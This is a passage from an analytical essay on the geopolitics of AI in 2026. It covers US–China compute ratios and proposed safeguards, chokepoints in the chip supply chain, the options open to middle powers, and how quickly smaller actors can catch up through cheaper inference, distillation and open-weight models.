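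Patell and Guest suggest several steps that the United States could take soon. It could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials known for restraint, and give Congress more control over first strikes and covert action. The wording of any new law would matter a lot. A 2014 bill on war powers defined a significant conflict as more than a week of combat by members of the armed forces, so it might not have covered an attack by AI systems that was over in a day. Patell and Guest think none of these steps would be enough alone, but several together might be.

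Stronger guarantees would need technology that doesn't exist yet. The most convincing would be AI that is unable to help with trampling, but developers can't yet make their models reliably refuse harmful requests. Such an AI would also have to refuse to build a successor without the same limits. Another possibility is "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked, though each side would try to fool the other's sensors. A third is a switch that automatically disables important American data centres if the United States strikes first.

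Patell and Guest's proposal for holding chips in escrow is the most practical of the bolder ideas. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. If the United States lost half its chips, it could run only half as many AI systems, just when it needed them most. The financial loss would hardly matter, since at $20,000 each, even all 14.4 million American H100-equivalents would be worth $288 billion, less than 1% of annual US output. The host could also count the chips, which would help with verification. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything like this today.

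### Where matters stood in late 2026

Official talks had fallen far short of all these ideas. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, Roytburg reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), while President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails. After President Xi visited Washington that month, they announced regular talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that neither government explained what would count as an incident. The White House said both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese government's version of the announcement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still calls it AI.

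The talks may become more useful. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Inspectors could use shared tests if the countries ever agreed on limits.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The rule is sensible, but compliance would be very hard to verify, and it wouldn't slow AI development. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to rented chips.

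Trump and Xi have both rejected calls from the American technology industry to slow AI development, according to *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety.

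Stronger warnings came from below the level of the presidents. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. The bill has not become law and would not bind China. But a country that already inspected its own data centres to enforce such a ban would find it easier to prove its compliance to others.

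### Does a lead of seven to one help?

A lead this large probably makes a broad agreement less likely. The United States expects to do well without one, so it has little reason to accept limits. China has more to gain from limits on the leader, which may be partly why Xi sounds more interested in coordination than Trump does. The side that is behind also gives up little by calling for cooperation. But China is unlikely to accept seven to one as a permanent ratio. Bessent said China was ordering few of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it wanted to build its own. A country that expects to make its own chips has a strong reason to avoid a treaty limiting how many it can have.

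The 1922 naval treaty shows that a much richer country can accept a modest lead. But at the time, the United States had a fleet it didn't want to pay for. In 2026 its companies are eager to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on chips, and they would lobby against any treaty that stopped them.

Two things could make the United States more willing to make a deal. One is that its lead in AI models is only months, much smaller than its lead in chips, so it can't be certain of winning. The other is fear of losing control of AI, which having seven times as many chips doesn't prevent. A deal to prevent that loss of control would still need limits that both sides could check, and limits on new chips and very large data centres would be the easiest to check.

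## What leverage do other countries have?

Other countries could seriously damage American or Chinese AI development by withholding the machines, chips and memory it depends on. But most would struggle to make that threat believable to the United States, because an embargo would work slowly and they rely on American protection. They can probably affect the terms of a US–China bargain, but to take part as equals they would have to act as a bloc and acquire far more compute than they are on course to have.

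### Who makes an AI chip

Most AI chips end up in the United States, but no country can make one alone. ASML builds its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines in the Netherlands with mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. TSMC uses them in Taiwan to make the processors. Japanese companies supply many of the tools and chemicals TSMC needs, including photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuit patterns. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of the high-bandwidth memory, which TSMC packages with the processors.

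Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled market shares for most of these steps. The photoresist share below is a common industry estimate, and the replacement times are rough guesses based on how long similar efforts have taken.

| Step | Main suppliers | Share | Time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | More than ten years |
| Leading-edge chip fabrication | Taiwan | 92% | Four to five years |
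| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | One to three years |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | About 79% | Three years or more |
| Photoresists | Japanese companies | About 90% | One to several years |
| Gallium, a metal used in some chips | China | 99% | A few years |

ASML shipped its first prototypes in 2006, and chipmakers began mass production with the machines only around 2019. TSMC announced its first advanced factory in Arizona in 2020 and started production there at the end of 2024, even though it was copying its own methods. (The 92% for Taiwan comes from a source that predates this factory, so the true share is probably a little lower.)

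Existing suppliers also need time to expand, though presumably less than a newcomer would. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), a shortage of advanced packaging in late 2024 eased during 2025 as TSMC added capacity. Memory then became the bottleneck, and that shortage will probably last through 2027, even though customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the ASML machines for them.

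Akimitsu's main finding is that concentration rises upstream, from finished AI models back to the machines and raw materials. By the measure used earlier for states, customers' use of AI models is as concentrated as if 8.7 companies shared it equally. The equivalent number is 7.1 for cloud computing, 2.4 for memory, 1.2 for packaging and 1 for lithography. The figure for models comes from a single service that routes customers' requests to different developers, so it may not represent the whole market, but the gap between models and the most concentrated upstream industries is too large for that to matter much.

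The effective number of countries that develop frontier models, however, fell from 3.4 in 2023 to 1.8 in 2026, about the same as for compute. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample, American organisations released 68, and organisations elsewhere released the other 17.

China dominates the supply of some of the most concentrated materials, producing nearly all gallium and processing about 90% of rare earths. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* that more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy come from China. Raising prices would achieve little, but cutting off an input altogether could stop production. If an input makes up 0.1% of a chip's cost, a tenfold increase in its price makes the chip only 0.9% more expensive.

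China banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024, but a long ban would encourage other countries to produce their own. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped making gallium because Chinese supplies were cheaper, and existing aluminium and zinc operations could yield about five times as much gallium as the world now produces. ASML's leverage is much more secure because it comes from decades of accumulated skill rather than a low price.

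### Who would lose most if supplies stopped?

Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in the chip supply. It traced chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and modelled a crisis in Taiwan and a break in trade. The estimate covers all semiconductors, including those in the cars and electronics that Chinese factories make.

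For AI chips alone, the United States has more to lose than China, which already makes many of its own. Four American chip designers took nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory in the second half of 2025 and still use 80% to 85% of TSMC's advanced packaging. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*.

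Even so, a halt in Taiwan's chip production would stop the American lead from growing but not quickly reverse it. At the end of 2025 the United States had about 14.4 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity and China had about 2 million. If the United States then got no new chips while Huawei kept making 880,000 H100-equivalents a year, the ratio would fall from about 7:1 to 5:1 after one year and to just under 4:1 after two.

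### When could a supplier use its position?

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) adds that even a supplier with a large market share may have little power if its customers hold large stocks or can quickly approve a substitute or build new capacity.

An embargo on AI chips takes effect slowly because the chips a country already has keep working for years. If a country's compute is growing 2.5-fold a year and its suppliers cut it off for six months, it keeps what it had but ends up with 63% of the compute it would otherwise have had (1/√2.5). An embargo on ASML's machines would be slower still, because chipmakers could keep using the ones they have, though refusing to repair them would hurt sooner. The suppliers with the fewest competitors may therefore have to wait longest for an embargo to work. If a software intelligence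 explosion ran for a few months on existing chips, an embargo that began at the same time would come too late.

Commercially, the suppliers are in a strong position. The four American chip designers spent about $30 billion on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, of which South Korean companies would have received roughly $25 billion. Without that memory, the designers could not make the chips for planned data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

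But South Korea, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands all rely on the United States for their defence, and Taiwan has no other plausible protector. The United States could respond to an embargo by imposing tariffs or sharing less intelligence. It also controls parts of the supply chain, since American companies make much of the chip-design software and ASML builds the light source for its machines in California. So far, the Dutch and Japanese governments have mostly used their position to help the United States restrict sales to China.

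A country can also lose a chokepoint by using it. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on photoresists and two other chip materials sold to South Korea. South Korean chip factories kept running by using their stocks and finding other sources, including a Japanese company's plant in Belgium, and they began to develop suppliers at home. Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

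Small countries are easier to pressure than large ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that chip-supplying states withhold advanced chips from any country that sets itself up as an unregulated "compute haven". Such a country would have no way to retaliate, and the United States would probably approve of the restriction.

AI could also make replacements quicker to develop. If replacing a supplier takes T years, research accounts for a fraction f of that time, and AI makes research ten times faster, the new time is

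T(1 − f) + Tf/10

Suppose copying ASML's machines would take 13 years, 80% of it research, while building a chip factory takes 4.5 years, 20% of it research. (The percentages are invented.) If AI made the research about ten times faster and nothing else changed, each would take a little under four years. ASML would lose most of its advantage, because much of what protects it is knowledge, while the factory would be finished only slightly sooner. Countries that control a chokepoint therefore have a reason to bargain before AI takes over research.

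### Does its place in the chain protect Taiwan?

A chokepoint might deter an attack even if its owner can't use it to make demands. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) argues that China would gain little by seizing TSMC, because the factories can't run without Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. Conquest would be far more tempting if TSMC needed nothing from abroad. The paper contrasts TSMC with oil and farmland, which a conqueror can use straight away.

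The threat of disabling TSMC deters China from attacking Taiwan only if China wants the company's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Xi's interest in Taiwan has little to do with chips, and that Chinese regulators are considering banning companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign chip factories. If China no longer needed TSMC and the United States still did, disabling it would hurt mainly the United States. That could give a Chinese government afraid of being left behind in a takeoff a reason to attack. President Trump expects the United States to have half of chip manufacturing by 2029, but the Council doubts that the new factories will make a real difference in time.

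### How much compute could Europe have?

Middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, skills or a place in the chip supply chain, have little compute of their own. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe's share of the world total at about 5%. Based on existing and announced data centres, it estimates that the share will rise to 8% in 2028, then fall back to just over 5% in 2031, or 21 of about 370 gigawatts. It also sketches a more ambitious path.

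| Region | Share in 2031, current plans | Share in 2031, ambitious European policy |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Just under 70% | About 60% |
| China | 15% | 13% to 14% |
| Europe | Just over 5% | 15% |
| Everyone else | 11% | About 11% |

On current plans, the effective number of actors would be about 2.0, even with all of Europe counted as one actor. The ambitious policy would raise it to about 2.4 and make Europe roughly level with China. Europe might even be ahead in computing capacity, because these shares measure electricity and Chinese chips do less computing per watt.

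The ambitious policy would require about 35 more gigawatts than current plans. If a gigawatt costs $40 billion, chips included, the extra capacity would cost $1.4 trillion, or around 1.3% of the European Union's output every year for five years. American companies might pay for much of it, but then they would own the chips.

Europe's record so far makes even the lower forecast look uncertain. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its "gigafactories", large public-private AI data centres. That month, OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips, and by December it was running about 100,000 of them. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that construction of the gigafactories had not begun by mid-2026. New data centres can wait up to seven years for a grid connection in Germany and up to ten in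 the Netherlands.

### Building a frontier model together

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers jointly build their own frontier models. They argue that a country without one must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose owners could cut it off, or use less AI and fall behind. Pooling makes sense because the cost of developing a model doesn't depend on how many countries use it. They also think talent is plentiful, since 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous because it includes people from those other countries who have long worked in the United States.

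Their cost estimates already look too low. They expected the leading computing cluster to cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and the leading training run to cost $6.6 billion in 2028. But a developer needs far more than one cluster, and Anthropic alone was spending nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure by late 2026. The European Union's €20 billion commitment would cover that spending for about seven months. The EU's five planned gigafactories would have about 100,000 chips each. If each chip had the computing power of 2.5 H100s, the total would be 1.25 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

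Anton Leicht, a Carnegie Endowment fellow who writes about middle powers, estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years and use about 3 million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By the same conversion, those chips are equivalent to 7.5 million H100s, more than the five large American developers had combined at the end of 2025. If world compute keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will be only about 6% of the total by the end of 2027.

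America's allies could afford this, since their economies add up to about $35 trillion and $125 billion a year is less than 0.4% of that. But their finance ministries would be borrowing for a project with no obvious customers, and Leicht expects every six months of delay to add another $100 billion to the cost.

The project would also need chips that the United States could refuse to sell. Leicht thinks the members would have to threaten to withhold ASML's machines or South Korean memory chips in return. That makes South Korea a crucial member, but he expects South Korea, Japan and Britain to prefer their own deals with Washington. He doubts that the project will happen.

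### Joining an American-led bloc

Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend a loose coalition in which allies host many of the data centres that American companies need. The United States is short of electricity and faces growing local opposition to new sites. Canada has hydroelectric power, Australia has sun, and the Nordic countries have cool weather and renewable energy. The Trump administration's Pax Silica initiative already aims to secure parts of the supply chain with partner countries.

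Private companies would pay for most of this, so it would cost governments much less than developing their own AI model. But governments would have to let companies build quickly. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million of its $10 billion lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. The model depends on many assumptions about costs that companies keep secret, but it suggests that faster permits would attract more data centres than subsidies would.

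Hosting compute would bring tax revenue and some influence. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare it to membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, and suggest that even a single-digit percentage of the world's compute would give a country leverage if it could credibly threaten to switch it off. That seems too optimistic while compute is growing fast. If Europe's expected 5.7% share went offline, the rest of the world would replace it in about four weeks at the current growth rate of 2.2-fold a year. At the much slower growth rate forecast in Europe 2031 for that year, replacing it would take three months.

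A threat to switch off data centres would work better if it protected a specific deal. Forethought suggests that middle powers install kill switches in American data centres on their soil, so that they could shut the centres down if the United States cut off their access to frontier AI. The companies that own the data centres would then have a strong reason to lobby Washington to keep to the deal. Hosting data centres also has physical risks. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

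By joining, allies could also give the United States the majority of world output it needs to outgrow everyone else, perhaps including them.

### Making what stays scarce

If AI makes intelligence cheap, whatever AI can't supply by itself becomes more valuable. Leicht would rather other countries focus on supplying those things than build a joint model, and gives the example of a cure for cancer. An AI might design the drug, but people still have to run the trials and build the factories. Europe, Japan and South Korea are good at that kind of work.

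Governments would need only enough compute to run AI models, and they could rent much of it. They would spend money on modernising factories and might give up some foreign investment, because Leicht wants them to stop American buyers from acquiring important manufacturers cheaply. He also advises them to offer data centres in exchange for a promise that they can buy any model sold in the United States. Forethought similarly recommends building factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors, and doubts that middle powers could catch up with American developers.

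This strategy fits a slow takeoff, in which factories and trials hold back growth for years. It would work less well if robots could soon build more robots, because the United States could then make the scarce goods itself. Leicht accepts that the United States would still have more leverage than its partners and a reason to replace them.

### Pressing for limits on superintelligence

Middle powers could instead try to stop anyone from building superintelligence. This would need almost no compute and little money, and it would appeal to countries that expect to bear the risks of AI without controlling it. But they would have to pressure both superpowers at once.

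In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht discusses a plan from two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, for middle powers to threaten to sabotage an ally's critical digital infrastructure. He calls the plan honest about what success would take, but sees no way the US government would let another country dictate its AI policy. He is probably right for now. Sabotage would also invite retaliation from the US, which most middle powers rely on for defence.

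Governments have agreed to something much milder. In November 2026 Canada and several other countries issued the Paris call for AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by endorsing advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral also joined (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). These companies would have been much less likely to join a call to stop building more capable models.

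### A seat at the table, or only influence?

Most proposals for a US–China agreement give other countries a secondary role. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would start with a governing council of only the United States and China. It allows for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development", but warns that more members would make the agreement less flexible. Adding the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and Germany separately would raise the number of pairs of members from one to 21, while adding them as a bloc would raise it to three.

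There are few signs of such a bloc. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can keep some technological independence only by working together, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds growing interest in cooperation. But the governments that control the strongest chokepoints also have the most to lose by annoying Washington, and for now they look more like separate suppliers than a third power.

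A treaty limiting chips would make the countries that supply them much more important, because inspectors would need their help to keep track of new chips. These countries could also help enforce the treaty by cutting off whichever superpower broke it. An embargo that both superpowers had accepted in advance would be easier to carry out than one that a small ally imposed alone. But the embargo would still be too slow to stop a country that broke the treaty by improving the software it ran on chips it already had.

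## Can small actors catch up as AI gets cheaper?

Small actors can probably get AI as good as today's best within about three years, and sooner if a larger developer gives its models away. But the leaders will have better AI by then, and many more chips to run it on. Falling costs are therefore likely to give many more actors access to powerful AI without adding many serious contenders for power.

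"Catching up" can mean reaching a fixed level of ability, such as that of the best model in December 2026. It can also mean matching the leader, which is harder because the leader keeps improving, or having enough compute to use AI on a large scale. A university that runs last year's best model on one machine has reached a fixed level of ability, but it is a year behind the leader and has too little compute to use AI on a large scale.

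### The cost of running AI

The cost of running AI of a given ability is falling very quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

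That is the cost of running a trained model, and it excludes what OpenAI spent developing GPT-5.6 Luna. An actor that only wants to use AI gains from the whole fall in price, as long as someone is willing to sell to it, but one that wants to build its own AI has to consider how the cost of training is changing.

The price of a given level of AI ability falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new ability, until competitors match it. If so, part of the early drop comes from shrinking profit margins, and the computing itself gets cheaper more slowly than the price falls.

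Other methods give very different results. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) adjusted the posted prices of AI services for model quality and found that they only about halved each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because newer models reason at greater length and so produce more text per task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year. The 13-fold figure is probably a fair guide to exam-style questions, but open-ended work seems to be getting cheaper much more slowly.

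### The cost of training it

The best current estimate is that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls tenfold each year. It comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which counts better training data as well as better algorithms and gives an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a lower estimate of threefold.

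The range is wide because developers seldom reveal how much compute they used, and because models soon get nearly full marks on any one benchmark. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It tracks only the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, so its estimate is closer to what an efficient follower could manage. But Epoch AI also compared GPT-3 with a much later OpenAI model trained with the same compute, which implies an improvement of only two- to fivefold a year.

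Compute itself also gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) report that the performance per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. At that pace, a tenfold reduction over one year in the compute needed for a task becomes a 14-fold reduction in its cost.

### How long it takes to reach the leader's present level

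Suppose the leader's budget is G times as large as a small actor's, and the cost of a given ability falls c-fold every year. The small actor can afford the leader's present level after

t = ln G / ln c

years. The table gives the result for three sizes of actor.

| Annual fall in cost | A tenth of the leader's budget | A hundredth | A thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
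| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 13-fold | 11 months | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 50-fold | 7 months | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

The 13-fold row describes the cost of running AI. At that rate, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget could, in 2.7 years, get as much work from AI at today's best level as the leader gets now. It could afford to train such a model itself after about three years at Epoch's central estimate, or after 6.3 years if training costs fell only threefold a year.

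The slowdown that Roodman and Bye found makes little difference to the 2.7 years. If the annual rate drops evenly (on a logarithmic scale) from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over two years and then stays there, the cost falls about 350-fold in those two years and a thousandfold in 2.7 years. The slowdown matters more for very small actors. One with a millionth of the leader's budget would wait about seven years, compared with 5.4 at a constant 13-fold rate.

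### Why cheaper AI also helps the leader

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that every actor, including the leader, gets better performance for the same money.

Suppose a model's performance rises by one point each time its developer spends ten times as much. A leader with a thousand times the budget of a small actor is then three points ahead. If better methods cut the cost of reaching any given performance to a tenth, both actors gain a point on the same budgets. After three such improvements, the small actor has reached the leader's original level, but the leader has also gained three points and is still three points ahead.

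If everyone learns the new methods, the performance effect only preserves the lead. But the lead can also widen, because leaders have raised their spending much faster than smaller developers have and keep some of their best methods to themselves.

A small actor with a fixed budget falls further behind if the leader's spending keeps growing. Suppose training becomes ten times more efficient each year and the leader also quadruples its spending each year, as Anthropic has been doing. Together, these have the same effect as increasing the leader's budget 40-fold each year at today's efficiency. At that rate, an actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget is 1.9 years behind today (ln 1000 / ln 40). If the small actor's budget stays the same, it will need three years to reach the leader's present level, so its lag will have grown to three years. To stay 1.9 years behind, it would have to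 quadruple its spending every year.

Some new methods also bring larger gains at larger scale. Epoch AI discusses an experiment that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of network. The transformer cut the compute needed for the same performance 6.3-fold in a small training run and 26-fold in a run 30 times larger. If two developers had both switched to the transformer at these scales, one with 30 times the other's compute would have ended up with a lead equivalent to about 124 times the compute under the older design. These runs were tiny by current standards, so nobody knows whether today's improvements favour large developers as strongly.

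Small actors catch up where better performance stops being useful. Software could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more spending can improve on that only slightly. But in a direct contest, such as automated trading, even a slight advantage can win most of the profit. A struggle for power during a takeoff would probably be more like trading, at least until AI approached some physical limit.

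### Copying methods and hiring people

The calculations so far assume that a small actor trains its own model with the latest methods. It may not know those methods, but it can also borrow much from the leaders.

Published ideas are the easiest thing for small developers to borrow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which examines whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published only some of the details.

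Copying has limits, though. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day it came out might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. Large developers can also copy small ones. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies with far less compute than the leaders, still use much more of it for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently can't copy everything they need.

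Leading developers also publish much less than they used to. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that by 2023, methods spread mainly when employees changed companies.

Small developers can lose researchers to larger ones as well as gain them. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. A researcher who leaves for a smaller company may save it compute by knowing which experiments failed, but doesn't add to its supply of chips.

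### Distillation and theft

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, can be very cheap. Developers have distilled DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

How well distillation works depends on the size of the student model. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work, and they still seem to need some trial-and-error training to become good at reasoning.

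Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, though not tenfold. That would help a medium-sized developer much more than a tiny one. If distillation saved three-quarters of the compute and efficiency improved tenfold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would cut its lag from twelve months to about five. One with a thousandth would cut its lag from three years to 2.4 years.

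Theft can help a small actor more, because a thief who copies a model's files gets everything the training run produced, including abilities the owner doesn't sell. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. A small actor with a stolen model could match the leader for a while, but would fall behind again when the leader finished its next model, unless it could steal that too.

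### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are the most important legal way for small actors to catch up, because users don't have to pay to train them.

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that it matched a score that a publicly available proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because the model didn't change.

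Most other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results from an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking and related skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

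| What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Cyber skills, August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

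Open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, which suggests that their developers prepare them for the public ones. Six months or more is probably a better guess than three for the lag on tasks that no model has been prepared for.

Even so, these models have become good enough for serious work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025. But they think Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3, another Chinese model, can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich.

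An actor with a thousandth of the leader's budget can be months behind instead of three years. Even a person with one consumer graphics card can run a model at most a year behind the best, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*.

A small actor that uses an open-weight model still depends on whoever trained it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open-weight releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. People who download such a model can run and adapt it, but they couldn't build the next one from what they have, and the companies that could build it are much larger than most of their users.

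It isn't clear that open-weight models' lag behind proprietary ones is shrinking. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for proprietary models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would take the lead in less than a year. But Epoch's estimate of the lag rose from three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026, and developers that learn partly by copying the leaders will find it harder to overtake them.

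### Are the channels narrowing?

Leading developers may keep their best models private or offer them only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Nobody else can distil such a model. If a leader used each new model privately for three months before releasing it, a competitor who seemed three months behind, judging by public releases, would really be six months behind.

Developers have also begun to act against distillation. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In October 2026 Anthropic reported distillation attempts on an industrial scale. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) explains that the company then stopped users from editing conversation history, a trick that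 can expose a model's reasoning.

Such measures will probably make distillation more expensive without ending it. A developer that needs 4 billion tokens could collect 4 million from each of a thousand accounts, which might look much like ordinary heavy use. Hiding a model's reasoning should help more, because the reasoning is especially useful for training.

The chip shortage threatens open-weight models more directly, because most of the best ones are Chinese. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expects to take twelve months or more between major releases, up from six, if it loses all access to overseas compute. If each of Moonshot's Kimi models is about two months behind the frontier at release, the lag would grow to eight months before the next one arrives on a six-month schedule, and to fourteen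 on a twelve-month schedule. Other developers' models would fill some of that gap.

Companies may also stop giving models away. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that Alibaba was releasing more of its models without their weights and that Meta had wavered. But Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer, and that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. Small actors will still have access to near-frontier models as long as one developer keeps publishing the weights, even if a few others stop.

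### Does a lag of a few months matter more as progress speeds up?

A lag of a few months now leaves a follower further behind in capability than it used to. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason at length appeared. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. A four-month lag therefore puts a follower nearly 5 points behind at the newer pace, compared with 2 at the older one.

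The actual gap is larger still, averaging 8 points since January 2026 according to Epoch AI, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two measures differ partly because the best score rises in jumps. If an open-weight model is slightly better than last spring's leader, its lag is counted only from the release of the next leader, even if that next model was far better.

If AI progress sped up, the same lag in months would mean a larger gap in capability. Mozilla puts the lag at 4.4 months. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 5.5 months, the leader can handle tasks 1.7 times as long as the follower can (2 to the power of 4.4/5.5). With the same lag, the ratio would be 4.6 if the doubling time fell to two months, and 21 if it fell to one month.

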